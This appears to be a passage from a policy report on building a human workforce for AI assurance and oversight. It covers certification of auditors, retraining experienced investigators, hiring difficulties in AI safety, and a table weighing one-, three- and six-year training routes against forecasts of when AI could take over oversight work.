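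The interviewees gave several reasons to make assurance a profession. They broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. Shared standards would let auditors and clients know in advance what evidence counts, and let customers compare systems. Some also thought standards would protect auditors' independence, because auditors could use them to show that an unwelcome finding is more than a personal opinion.

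The interviewees disagreed about what AI assurance consists of and who should certify the people doing it. When asked who should write the standards, people from several organisations suggested their own. Some worried that standards would turn into checklists, so that an auditor might confirm that a company had carried out an impact assessment without asking whether it was any good.

The methods also change quickly. One interviewee estimated that the practices for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Certificates in current test methods could therefore be out of date before many people have earned them.

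Groves and colleagues conclude that certification won't solve every problem and recommend modular tracks, so that people can qualify in the specialisms they use. Their fifteen interviews can show which arguments exist, but not how widely people hold them. People who run certification schemes would also gain from a requirement to be certified. The most useful finding for staffing is that nobody is likely to have deep expertise in all three areas. A law that required every auditor to have it would therefore leave almost nobody eligible. Requiring it of the team as a whole would avoid this and suit the lead-auditor arrangement that Brundage and colleagues propose.

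### Retraining experienced professionals

Retraining could supply people much sooner than a new degree course. Bank examiners, forensic accountants, accident investigators and lawyers already have many of the necessary skills. A country could probably find the 25 investigators estimated earlier among people with long experience of other kinds of investigation, and within a year teach them to work with AI specialists.

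However, experienced people often struggle to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

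Employers described the opposite problem. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round seemed immediately qualified. Yet some posts stayed empty for months. The article suggests that employers fear a bad hire and struggle to judge credentials from other fields, so they look for signs of familiarity with the AI safety community instead. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, commented that several people had told her former officials were too rigid for AI safety. This objection is odd for regulatory jobs, where government experience is likely to be useful.

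The employers have some reason to be cautious. One organisation found that people with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. Many of the jobs were in operations or communications, and a forensic investigator applying to investigate AI incidents might have an easier time. Paid trials would help because they let employers judge the work itself, but they require time from senior staff, who already have too little.

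### Starting in 2027

The value of long training depends on when AI could take over the job. The table follows three hypothetical people who start training in January 2027 and qualify after one, three and six years. It compares two forecasts. The first is 2029, the later of the dates given by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the second is 2050, the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The table makes the harsh assumption that human oversight work ends at the start of the forecast year. The last column treats the two dates as equally likely.

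| Training | Qualified in January | Years of work before 2029 | Years of work before 2050 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2028 | 1 | 22 | 11.5 |
| 3 years | 2030 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 years | 2033 | 0 | 17 | 8.5 |

On these assumptions, six years of training would have to make a person about 35 per cent more useful per year than one year of training would to justify the wait, and three years would have to make them 15 per cent more useful. Those are modest gains for a job that depends on experience, so the chance of an early date doesn't by itself make long training a mistake.

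The calculation changes if a year of oversight in 2028 is worth far more than one in 2040, which could be true if decisions about the first transformative systems are hard to reverse. Only the person with one year of training is ready by 2028, in time for the first Illinois audits. If the capability arrives in 2027, as in the fastest forecasts, none of the three is ready, and oversight depends on people who are already qualified or can learn on the job. An apprentice, for example, can do useful work reading transcripts under supervision long before she is fully trained.

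Some of the work will probably continue after the forecast date, because economic change could come years after AI reaches the forecast capability, and some decisions may still need an accountable person. If so, which skills a programme teaches matters as well as how long the training takes.

Knowledge of particular tests will probably become outdated fastest. A person who learns to get past one model's safeguards or to use one transcript tool may have to start again with the next generation of models or tools, and AI is already good at running standard tests. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They also said experienced engineers got more out of AI tools than beginners, because they noticed when the AI's code was badly designed. That would favour people who can judge AI's work over people who can only produce similar work.

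Skills in investigation and law should last longer than knowledge of current test methods. Whichever model caused the harm, an investigator needs to know how to preserve evidence, question a reluctant witness and test one account against another. A regulator needs to know what a statute allows and how to write an order that will survive an appeal. AI may become good at all of this too, but courts and legislatures change their procedures slowly, and people who understand how an agency makes decisions will probably remain useful in the meantime. A sensible course for 2027 would therefore spend most of its time on evidence and institutions, and teach current test methods through real cases that teachers can replace each year.

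Even people who expect transformative AI soon can make a good case for training staff now. Future mentors can only come from today's juniors, so a country that waits for proof of demand will have nobody to teach the people it then wants to hire. The direct cost is also small. MATS gives each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, or about $3.2 million for 120 people, before housing, meals and staff. That is less than a twentieth of what donors recently committed to METR.

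The case against a large expansion is also strong. Fellowships already produce more people than the field can employ, and hundreds apply for some jobs. Extra graduates would do little to relieve the shortage of senior staff for several years, by which time AI might be doing much of the work. A government that expects the capability by 2029 would do better to retrain experienced investigators and fund posts for them. A government that expects the later date has time to train beginners as well, but would still have to pay senior staff to supervise them.
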